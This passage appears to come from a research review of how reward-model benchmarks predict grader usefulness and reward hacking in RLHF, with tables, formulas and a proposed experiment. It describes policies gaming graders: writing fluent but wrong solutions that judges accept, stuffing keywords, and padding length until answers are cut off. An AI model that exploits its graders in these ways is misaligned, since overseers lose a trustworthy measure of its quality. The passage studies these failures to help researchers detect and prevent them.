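| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
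| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, trained longer and faster | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 graders, the one with the highest benchmark score performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points in PPO. A grader that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by 6.1 points. Among graders whose base model and training prompts both matched the PPO setup, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about 60. Only the graders with flipped preferences did clearly worse.

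Across all 17 graders, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.72 with PPO results. Without the three graders with flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore help a user avoid a very bad grader, but in this experiment, choosing the highest scorer among the rest would have been a mistake.

The main reason was a mismatch between the grader's base model and the policy. With the same training data and settings, switching the grader's base from Llama to Tulu lowered its benchmark score by 5 points but raised the policy's score by 5.9. Training the grader only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, did less harm, lowering the policy's score by 1 to 2 points. Even graders with identical settings led to PPO results that differed by about a point.

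The mismatched models, Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues used only graders that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so they didn't test less closely related pairs.

RewardBench 2 therefore advises users to copy the top grader's training data and method instead of using the grader itself. Users can apply these to a model from the same lineage as the policy. But this isn't always possible. For example, Skywork never released the preference data behind the grader that leads the RewardBench 2 table.

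It's unclear how general the mismatch problem is. In Skywork's experiments, a Llama-based grader produced the best policy even when the policy was a Qwen model. In the DPO experiment, a grader built on the same Llama 3.1 8B model as the policy did not improve it, while several less closely related graders did. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so a policy that improved and then got worse would still have scored well.

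*R-Align* used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen3-8B policy with each of two LLM judges that had nearly equal benchmark scores. One was Qwen3-14B, and the other was RRM-32B, which was trained to reason before giving its verdict. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average test score kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right verdict, wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Right verdict, wrong reason, RRM-32B |
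|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns show how often a judge gave the correct verdict but an explanation that missed the real difference between the responses. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but cite the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with that judge could earn more reward by adding bullet points without becoming any kinder.

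In the same paper, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38. A HelpSteer3 score that counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was also right correlated at 0.95. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's explanation matched, so that score partly reflects agreement with Gemini. A judge's written explanation may also differ from what determined its verdict.

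NVIDIA found something similar when choosing a reward model for one of its own policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but that a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better ArenaHard result. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best ArenaHard results. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a math competition test than the smallest, with 7 billion, while coding results hardly differed.

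### Why an accurate grader can slow training down

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. Razin and colleagues study this through reward variance, which measures how far apart a grader's scores are for responses that the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

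Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair or a poor answer to a prompt, each with probability one third. It could also write gibberish, but almost never does.

| Answer | True quality | Grader A's score | Grader B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Grader A ranks every pair correctly, while grader B prefers the poor answer to the fair one. In a simple version of policy gradient training, each step changes an answer's log-odds in proportion to $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. Grader A's scores are all within 0.01 of the average, so the policy barely changes. Grader B scores the good answer 0.6 above the average, and in the first step the policy's true quality rises 40 times as fast as it does with grader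 A.

The order reverses for best-of-N, where the size of the gap doesn't matter. With three draws, grader A's picks average 0.83 in quality and grader B's average 0.72.

Multiplying all of grader A's scores by 50 would speed up training. But a user who put both graders on a common scale using all the responses they might score wouldn't notice the problem, because the low score for gibberish makes grader A's overall range look normal. GRPO, another common training algorithm, divides by the spread of scores for each prompt, which should remove most of the difference in this example. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also hold in practice for GRPO.

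"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The paper also proves that which of two graders is better can depend on the policy, because different policies tend to write different responses. Low variance might explain why Llama-based graders did so little for the Tulu policy, but nobody seems to have checked.

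In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as a stand-in for human judgment and trained five reward models to imitate it. They varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy, a small model called Pythia-2.8B. The rest came from other models.

| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on other models' responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
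|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0 | 66.0 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 73.2 | 65.6 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 75.8 | 64.0 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 75.4 | 61.6 | 0.44 |
| 0% | 76.2 | 58.7 | 0.31 |

A public benchmark resembles the second column because its responses come from other models. It would rank the last grader first, even though that grader is the least accurate on the responses it would score in training and distinguishes least between them. Graders of this kind improved the policy slowly and tended to cause reward hacking.

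The team also tried two perfectly accurate graders, ArmoRM itself and a version with its scores squeezed together. Across the five imitation graders and the squeezed one, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on other models' responses had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the squeezed grader was perfectly accurate but deliberately made the policy improve slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

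A useful grader needs accuracy as well as high variance. If grader B had put the poor answer first, the policy would have quickly learned to give poor answers. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score most but didn't improve true quality most, because the model was inaccurate. Training with the imitation graders could beat training with ArmoRM at first, but over longer runs, true quality leveled off sooner with the imitation graders and sometimes fell.

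Before a training run, a user can have the policy write several responses to each of a few hundred training prompts, then check how much the grader's scores vary within each prompt. People can label a sample of these responses to measure the grader's accuracy on the kind of output it would score in training. This costs far less than training a policy with every candidate grader.

Standard accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that different mistakes affect training differently, and proposes a measure that accounts for their harm. This measure usually predicted training results better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with those results could still be weak.

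### Prediction that was always poor and prediction that got worse

A benchmark can predict usefulness poorly for two reasons. It may never have measured what matters in training, or it may have measured it reasonably well until builders began tuning graders to the benchmark. Only the second is a second-order Goodhart effect. New test items may help in that case, but a benchmark that never predicted usefulness needs a different kind of test.

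To separate the two, researchers need graders that nobody tuned to the benchmark. A simple model would be

$$U_i = a + bM_i + cT_i + e_i$$

where $U_i$ is a grader's measured usefulness, $M_i$ its benchmark score, $T_i$ is 1 if its builder tuned it to the benchmark and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is everything else. If prediction was always poor, the scatter in $e_i$ will be large even among untuned graders. If tuning made it worse, $c$ will be negative, meaning that tuned graders are less useful than untuned ones with the same score.

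There is strong evidence that benchmark scores predicted graders' usefulness poorly from the start. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) created ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in their training data, then treated each in turn as the true standard for the others. Nobody had tuned these models to a leaderboard, yet accuracy had only a weak positive relationship with the quality of the resulting policies. Razin and colleagues' five imitation graders were not tuned to a leaderboard either.

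Malik and colleagues' PPO results mostly belong here too, because they hadn't tuned their graders to RewardBench 2. Some graders were trained on Skywork's data, which its builders had selected with older benchmarks in mind. But the mismatch between Llama and Tulu also hurt graders trained only on Tulu's data, so benchmark tuning can't be the whole explanation. The same pattern appeared with the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE.

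*Personalized RewardBench*, the benchmark of individual users' preferences, suggests that matching the benchmark to the use can help. Its scores predicted both best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks' scores did.

Evidence that RewardBench scores became worse predictors over time is much weaker. Frick and colleagues write that as reward models have improved, RewardBench's correlation with training results has become negative among top models. But they measured the correlation only once, so their data don't show a decline. They also chose popular, high-scoring graders, which leaves little variation in RewardBench scores. The comparisons in *R-Align* and *Nemotron-Cascade* don't show a decline either, because neither includes a group of graders that clearly predates the benchmarks.

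PPE's published scores allow a rough comparison over time. The table shows four successive leaders of RewardBench. The last column is roughly the probability that a grader scores a correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Grader | Leading in 2024 | RewardBench | Agreement with PPE's human votes | Separation of correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | March | 82.7 | 62.9% | 0.58 |
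| ArmoRM-8B | June | 90.4 | 60.6% | 0.60 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | June | 92.0 | 59.3% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | September | 93.8 | 56.6% | 0.55 |

As the top RewardBench score rose by 11 points, the top-scoring grader's agreement with human votes fell by 6. This is consistent with second-order Goodhart effects. But RewardBench's hardest chat items penalize polished answers that miss the point, so later leaders may have learned to ignore qualities that Arena users like. The values in the last column don't fall steadily, and four graders are too few to tell which explanation is right.

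*R-Align* hints at how tuning could do damage. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, with no reward for good explanations, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5. But the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%, as it did on the other two benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed no consistent change.

A direct test would require little new work. Frick and colleagues scored Starling-RM-34B on PPE but didn't use it to train a policy. Adding Starling and other graders from before March 2024 to the DPO experiment would show whether RewardBench predicted training results better for graders whose builders couldn't have tuned them to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues' 113 graders could provide a similar test for best-of-N, because they include both outside graders and the team's own. The team reported one correlation for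 all 113. Calculating it separately for each group, using scores on the original RewardBench, would show whether the outside graders were less useful than their scores would predict.

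## Judging whether grader selection makes reward hacking worse

A weak policy trained with a highly ranked grader does not prove that choosing graders by benchmark adds to reward hacking. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, for example, the policy trained with the top-scoring grader may have exploited the grader's errors, or it may have learned very little.

### What to compare

Suppose a user has a pool of graders, and let $H$ be the amount of hacking each one would cause in the same training run. For example, $H$ could be the part of the rise in the grader's score that an independent measure of quality doesn't confirm. A user without a benchmark picks at random and gets the pool's average $H$. A user with a benchmark compares $K$ graders and takes the top scorer. If benchmark scores and hacking are jointly normal across the pool, the expected difference is

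$$\mathbb{E}[H_{\text{top}}] - \mathbb{E}[H] = \rho\,\kappa_K\, s_H$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between benchmark score and hacking, $s_H$ is the standard deviation of $H$, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum from the winner's curse formula (1.77 for 16 graders).

The sign of $\rho$ determines the effect:

- If $\rho$ is negative, graders with higher scores have fewer errors that a policy can exploit, so selection reduces hacking.
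- If $\rho$ is zero, selection has no effect on hacking, even if the winner's score is inflated.
- If $\rho$ is positive, selection increases hacking, and comparing more graders makes it worse. With $\rho = 0.3$, the best of 16 graders would cause about half a standard deviation more hacking than the average one.

A grader's luck on the test items is unrelated to its errors on a policy's outputs, so the winner's curse only moves $\rho$ toward zero. $\rho$ can be positive only if the benchmark rewards an exploitable trait, such as a preference for length, or misses an error that tends to come with higher accuracy.

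### Overoptimization curves

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described how true quality changes as a policy optimizes against a flawed grader. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of those to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

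They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-N, this is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and 3.6 nats for best-of-100. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

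Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the grader's errors undo the improvement. Both depend on the grader and the optimization method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it with results up to N = 60,000.

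Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. The team also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, regardless of size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this were true of graders in general, benchmark scores would predict reward hacking well. But the team's reward models all had the same architecture and were trained on the same gold model's labels of the policy's own responses, whereas graders on a public leaderboard differ in many more ways.

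The curves also show how selection could backfire. Suppose grader 1 has a higher $\alpha$ and a higher $\beta$ than grader 2. In best-of-N, grader 1 does better at first but does worse once $d$ exceeds $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)/(\beta_1-\beta_2)$. A benchmark of ordinary responses mostly measures performance near the start of the curve, so it may rank grader 1 higher even if the user plans to optimize far beyond the crossing point.

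### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response, with values and probabilities taken from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026).

| Response | True value | Share of samples | Grader A's ranking | Grader B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 49% | Tied for first | Second |
| Fair | 0.6 | 49% | Tied for first | Third |
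| Bad | 0.4 | 2% | Last | First |

A benchmark draws pairs of responses from these samples, with each pair containing two different kinds. About 92.5% of the pairs have a good response and a fair one. Grader B gets all of those right and the rest wrong, so it scores 92.5%. Grader A guesses on the good-fair pairs and gets the rest right, so it scores 53.8%.

In best-of-N, B picks a bad response if there is at least one among the N. Otherwise it picks a good one, or a fair one if all N are fair. The average true value of its picks is

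$$Q_B(N) = 0.4\,(1-0.98^N) + 0.9\,(0.98^N - 0.49^N) + 0.6 \times 0.49^N$$

Grader A picks at random among the good and fair responses, so its average is 0.75 unless every response is bad.

| N | True value of A's picks | True value of B's picks | Share of B's picks that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 17 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 29% |
| 18 | 0.750 | 0.748 | 30% |
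| 100 | 0.750 | 0.466 | 87% |

Choosing by benchmark increases hacking at both N = 4 and N = 100, but it raises quality by 0.09 at N = 4 and lowers it by 0.28 at N = 100. At N = 4, 8% of B's picks are bad responses that win because of B's error. A almost never picks such a response, but B is still the better choice. Selection can therefore both increase hacking and improve the policy, so an experiment on compounding should measure hacking and quality separately.

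The benchmark gives B's error the weight it has in ordinary samples, but best-of-100 gives it far more. The labels are correct, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change the result. A benchmark with equal numbers of good-fair, good-bad and fair-bad pairs would score A at 83% and B at 33%. Choosing by those scores would give the right grader for best-of-100 but the wrong one for best-of-4.

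An error matters only if optimizing the policy can make the affected responses common. If a share $p$ of responses are bad, B falls behind A at roughly $N = 0.36/p$, or about 1,800 when one response in 5,000 is bad. A benchmark of 1,865 pairs would probably contain only one or two pairs with such a response, so B would score almost 100%.

Reinforcement learning can exploit rarer grader errors, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely with each step. Shifting the policy entirely onto responses that had probability $p$ requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the initial policy, which is 3.9 nats for a probability of 2% and 13.8 nats for one in a million. If training stops well below that divergence, the error does little damage.

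There isn't always a safe amount of optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a policy with five possible outputs and a true average reward of 0.31. With one flawed grader, the true reward under best-of-N rises to 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10 as N increases. With another, which overrates an output that the policy can easily reach, the true reward falls from the start.

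A user can look for common errors of this kind by sampling 100 responses to each of a few prompts and reading the ones the grader scores highest. On 20 prompts, about 17 of B's picks would be bad.

### Why similar accuracy can lead to different results

Real graders with similar accuracy also differ in how much optimization they can withstand. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Xueru Wen and colleagues used their ten flipped-label reward models as gold models for one another. They measured the result of optimizing against a proxy as

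$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized against the gold model itself. A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

The researchers compared the results with the regressional form of Goodhart's law, assuming that true quality and the grader's noise are independent and normally distributed. In that case, accuracy alone determines how much of a rise in the grader's score is real. With accuracy $a$, the real share is

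$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the number, not the policy. The share is 50% for a grader with 75% accuracy and about 90% for one with 90% accuracy. True quality also never falls in this model, however far the optimization goes.

Some of the best-of-N results didn't fit. True quality hardly fell as N increased with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even though the proxies' accuracies were similar in both cases. The proxies' errors in the second case must therefore have been more than independent noise. Part of the difference may come from the gold models, though, because the second was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped.

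Accuracy also depended on the type of test pair for its predictive value. It was most predictive of PPO results when measured on pairs of a top response and a middling one, and of best-of-N results when measured on pairs of a middling response and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further toward top-ranked responses, so the grader's errors on those responses matter more.

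A grader's accuracy can also change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the initial policy's responses, which the reward model learned from, and the responses it later scores. The reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from those initial responses. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, collecting more responses from the initial policy won't solve the problem, because the best fit to them is generally not the best fit to later ones.

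Their solution is to retrain the reward model several times on the same pairs, each time giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. For a current policy $\pi$ and an initial policy $\pi_1$, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

On a summarization task and a chatbot task, this produced better policies than standard training, without new labels. The improvement suggests that some reward model errors affect the final policy but don't show up in the model's accuracy on early responses. A benchmark given before training can measure at most that early accuracy.

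### Designing a benchmark to predict overoptimization

A benchmark might avoid these problems if its designers chose the items for how well they predict overoptimization. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried 16 designs on 14 public reward models. They used math problems, where a checkable answer provides the true standard, and measured each reward model's overoptimization with best-of-N up to N = 1,024:

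$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $f$ is the fitted curve for true quality, $g$ is the curve for the grader's own score, and $k$ is the largest amount of optimization. When $\gamma$ is zero, the two curves match. Measuring $\gamma$ directly takes more than 500,000 scores per grader, so they looked for a benchmark that could predict it with less work. For one policy, the table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ five of the benchmark designs explained.

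| Correct responses | Wrong responses | How the benchmark scores a grader | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from an unaligned GPT-4 | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.82 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | Must rank the correct one above all nine | 0.94 |
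| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | Must rank every correct one above every wrong one | 0.94 |

The original RewardBench's math section used the first design, which predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so graders could tell them apart by length. Most of the improvement came from removing that clue and drawing wrong answers from many models.

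The design that best predicted overoptimization was not the best predictor of PPO results. A design with an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ had only 0.74 for PPO results, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimization. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a Goodhart effect is weak because a gap of this size could easily be due to chance with 14 reward models. Kim and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that strict all-or-nothing scoring suits best-of-N because it needs the right response to come first, but PPO also needs useful scores for the other responses.

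Two features of the experiment make the high $r^2$ values less impressive. The benchmark used the same 500 problems used to measure $\gamma$, so a grader's familiarity with those problems would affect both. Also, $\gamma$ counts every gap between score and quality, including gaps caused by noise, so a design can predict it partly by measuring ordinary accuracy.

One smaller result suggests that selecting graders by benchmark could do harm. Across nine reward models used for best-of-16 sampling, safety scores on RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with how appropriately the policy complied with or refused requests. Choosing a reward model by those scores would therefore have tended to produce a worse policy. But the experiment didn't measure hacking, and Kim and colleagues warn that using GPT-4o-mini to judge which responses were appropriate made the results unstable.

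### Forecasting the effect of a new grader

A user who is about to replace one grader with another may be able to forecast the effect without a benchmark. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, do this with samples from the current policy and scores from both graders. For a feature $f$ of a response, such as its length, the forecast change is

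$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

where $\Delta r$ is the new grader's score minus the old one's, the covariance is among responses to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ here is a constant that depends on how long training continues. If longer responses to a prompt gain more from the switch than shorter ones, the policy will write longer responses.

The team tested this by training eight altered copies of a reward model, which gave more or less reward for features such as headers, lists and closing summaries. They fixed every forecast in advance, then ran 54 training runs starting from six policies. Two of the altered copies made responses run to the length limit. With those set aside, the method correctly forecast the direction of all 20 changes for which it made a consistent prediction. It also explained 82% of the variation in the size of the changes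 to headers, lists and length after 200 steps.

Hacking was harder to forecast. Zixiao Wang and colleagues measured it as "rent", the original reward model's score minus a gold score from two stronger reward models. The forecast ranking of the six altered graders had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The observed ranking had reversed by then, so a short trial run would also have picked the wrong grader.

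The worked example shows how switching graders can improve quality at first and then reduce it. Suppose grader A gives good, fair and bad responses scores of 1, 1 and 0, and grader B gives them 1, 0 and 2. For the original policy, the covariance between true value and the change in score is about +0.06, so the forecast is that switching from A to B will improve quality. Now suppose training against B has made 70% of responses good, 9% fair and 21% bad. The covariance is then about −0.14, and further training lowers quality. The forecast was right about the first steps, but the policy then moved to responses that were rare in the original sample.

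The researchers recommend recomputing the covariance at a checkpoint during training and tracking how far the policy has moved. Their exploratory analysis suggested that the reversal was related to how much farther the policies had moved. But they studied only one small policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a follow-up test didn't confirm that moving farther lowers the gold score.

### Recent cases of hacked graders

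Policies can exploit a grader even when nobody chose it by a benchmark. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately superficial reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because answers were missing. Responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which cut off the final answer line, and the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The model was right on 66% of the questions it still answered, though there were only about 35. A policy whose measured quality falls after hacking may therefore still have the underlying skill.

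In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator accepted. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

Errors can also be concentrated in a few types of response. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a sound response and one that exploits a known weakness. On average, the models scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs where the other response had dropped its expressions of uncertainty.

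Both levels of Goodhart's law appear in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes a system that automatically improves prompts for AI agents. The developers tuned a judge's prompt on a small subset of their data until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement was 51.9% on the full suite of 54 code repositories. Separately, the system's optimizer exploited one judge that favored certain keywords by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The paper doesn't compare the tuned judge with an untuned one, so it can't show whether tuning made the hacking worse.

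*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. The team used reinforcement learning to train computer-use agents, with rewards from three LLM judges or from the environment's rule-based checks. Two of the judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, had F1 scores of 66.7 and 59.8 on the team's benchmark with the same underlying model. But training with CUAJudge raised reward by 25.0 points that the rule-based checks didn't confirm, compared with only 2.9 points for OS-Themis. Choosing the one of these two with the higher benchmark score would therefore have led to more reward hacking.

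Choosing either CUAJudge or OS-Themis over the other would not have meant a worse policy. Agents trained with CUAJudge succeeded on 24.8% of test tasks on average, and those trained with OS-Themis on 24.1%, a difference well within the noise. SeekJudge, the team's own judge, had the highest benchmark score of the three (74.2) and produced the best agents (29.8%). The measure of hacking is imperfect because the rule-based checks make mistakes. On an existing benchmark, people reviewed 71 cases where such checks disagreed with a strong LLM judge, and they sided with the judge more often than with the checks.

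### Why selection may still be better than no selection

Without a benchmark, users might choose graders by reputation or convenience, and they may choose worse. Suppose the pool in the worked example also contains a grader that ranks everything backwards. The benchmark still picks B, and B now beats a random choice from the pool up to N = 40, compared with N = 17 when the pool contained only A and B. When a benchmark screens out more bad graders, its pick remains better than a random choice under more optimization.

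Accurate judges were also harder to exploit in Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026). Small models trained on grade-school math problems with rewards from LLM judges that couldn't see the correct answers. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a correct answer from the policy above an incorrect one. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that started at 33% accuracy. "Fooled fraction" measures how much more often the judge accepted wrong answers after 100 to 150 steps, from 0 for no change to 1 if it accepted all of them.

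| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled fraction | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |

Choosing the judge with the highest AUC would have led to the least hacking and the best policy. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy in the study, AUC and the fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is probably too narrow, since several combinations share a judge or a policy.

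Even with the best judge, no combination raised average accuracy by more than 4 points, and policies learned to write fluent solutions with small mistakes. In one accepted answer, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judges Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B also differed, despite having almost the same AUC.

These results support choosing a judge by testing it on the policy's own answers to the same kind of problem, which most public benchmarks can't provide. Haosen Wang didn't compare the judges' scores on a public benchmark, so the experiment can't show whether choosing by those scores would have led to the same judge.

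Zixiao Wang and colleagues provide further support. Besides the altered graders, they tested three ordinary upgrades, replacing a reward model trained on 3,000 preference pairs with one trained on 20,000 or 80,000. All three upgrades lowered rent and raised the gold score, and their ranking stayed the same through step 200. But length and formatting also increased, and the gold score came from other reward models, which may also reward both. The result shows that a better-trained grader can reduce hacking, but because the team didn't choose the upgrades by benchmark score, it doesn't show that a leaderboard can be used to find one.

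### An experiment that would test compounding

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how strongly a benchmark influences the choice of grader and then measures hacking in the resulting policies. One could work as follows:

1. Collect about 100 graders with different base models and training data, including some that predate the benchmark. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between benchmark score and hacking takes about 85 graders for an 80% chance of success.
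2. Score every grader on a public benchmark and on new items built in the same way.
3. Train the same policy with each grader, using the same prompts, number of steps and settings, with at least two runs per grader.
4. Record each grader's score, an independent measure of quality and the KL divergence throughout training.
5. Draw many random pools of 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64 graders from the results, and take the grader with the highest public score from each pool. A pool of one represents choosing without a benchmark.
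6. Plot average hacking and average quality against pool size.

Selection makes hacking worse if hacking rises with pool size, and protects against it if hacking falls. Quality needs its own plot because quality and hacking can rise together, as they do at N = 4 in the worked example. Repeating the last two steps with scores from the new items would show whether any harm is specific to the public items or comes from the way the benchmark's designers build items.

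Training has to continue long enough for rankings to reverse, which took between 30 and 200 steps in Zixiao Wang and colleagues' experiment. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, as well as at the same step, would help distinguish a grader that is easy to exploit from one that only trains the policy faster.

The measure of quality must not share the graders' biases. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses to new tasks with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then tracks the gap between their scores. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow, because it shifts the gap by the same amount throughout training. But the effect of a preference for length grows as responses get longer. If both judges have that preference, the gap will understate the hacking.

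*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies that had hacked their judges did worse on tests of the skill they had trained on, but some lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares responses. The researchers suspect that this judge favored the same features the policies had learned to exploit. Checkable answers and blind human ratings would be safer measures than an LLM judge.

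Drawing pools from finished graders tests only the effect of choosing among them. To test tuning, researchers could take one recipe for a reward model and adjust its settings over 0, 10 or 100 rounds, keeping whatever improves the benchmark score. Control graders would go through the same number of rounds, but with new test items each time. If policies hacked the benchmark-tuned graders more than the control graders, repeated use of the same items would be the likely cause.

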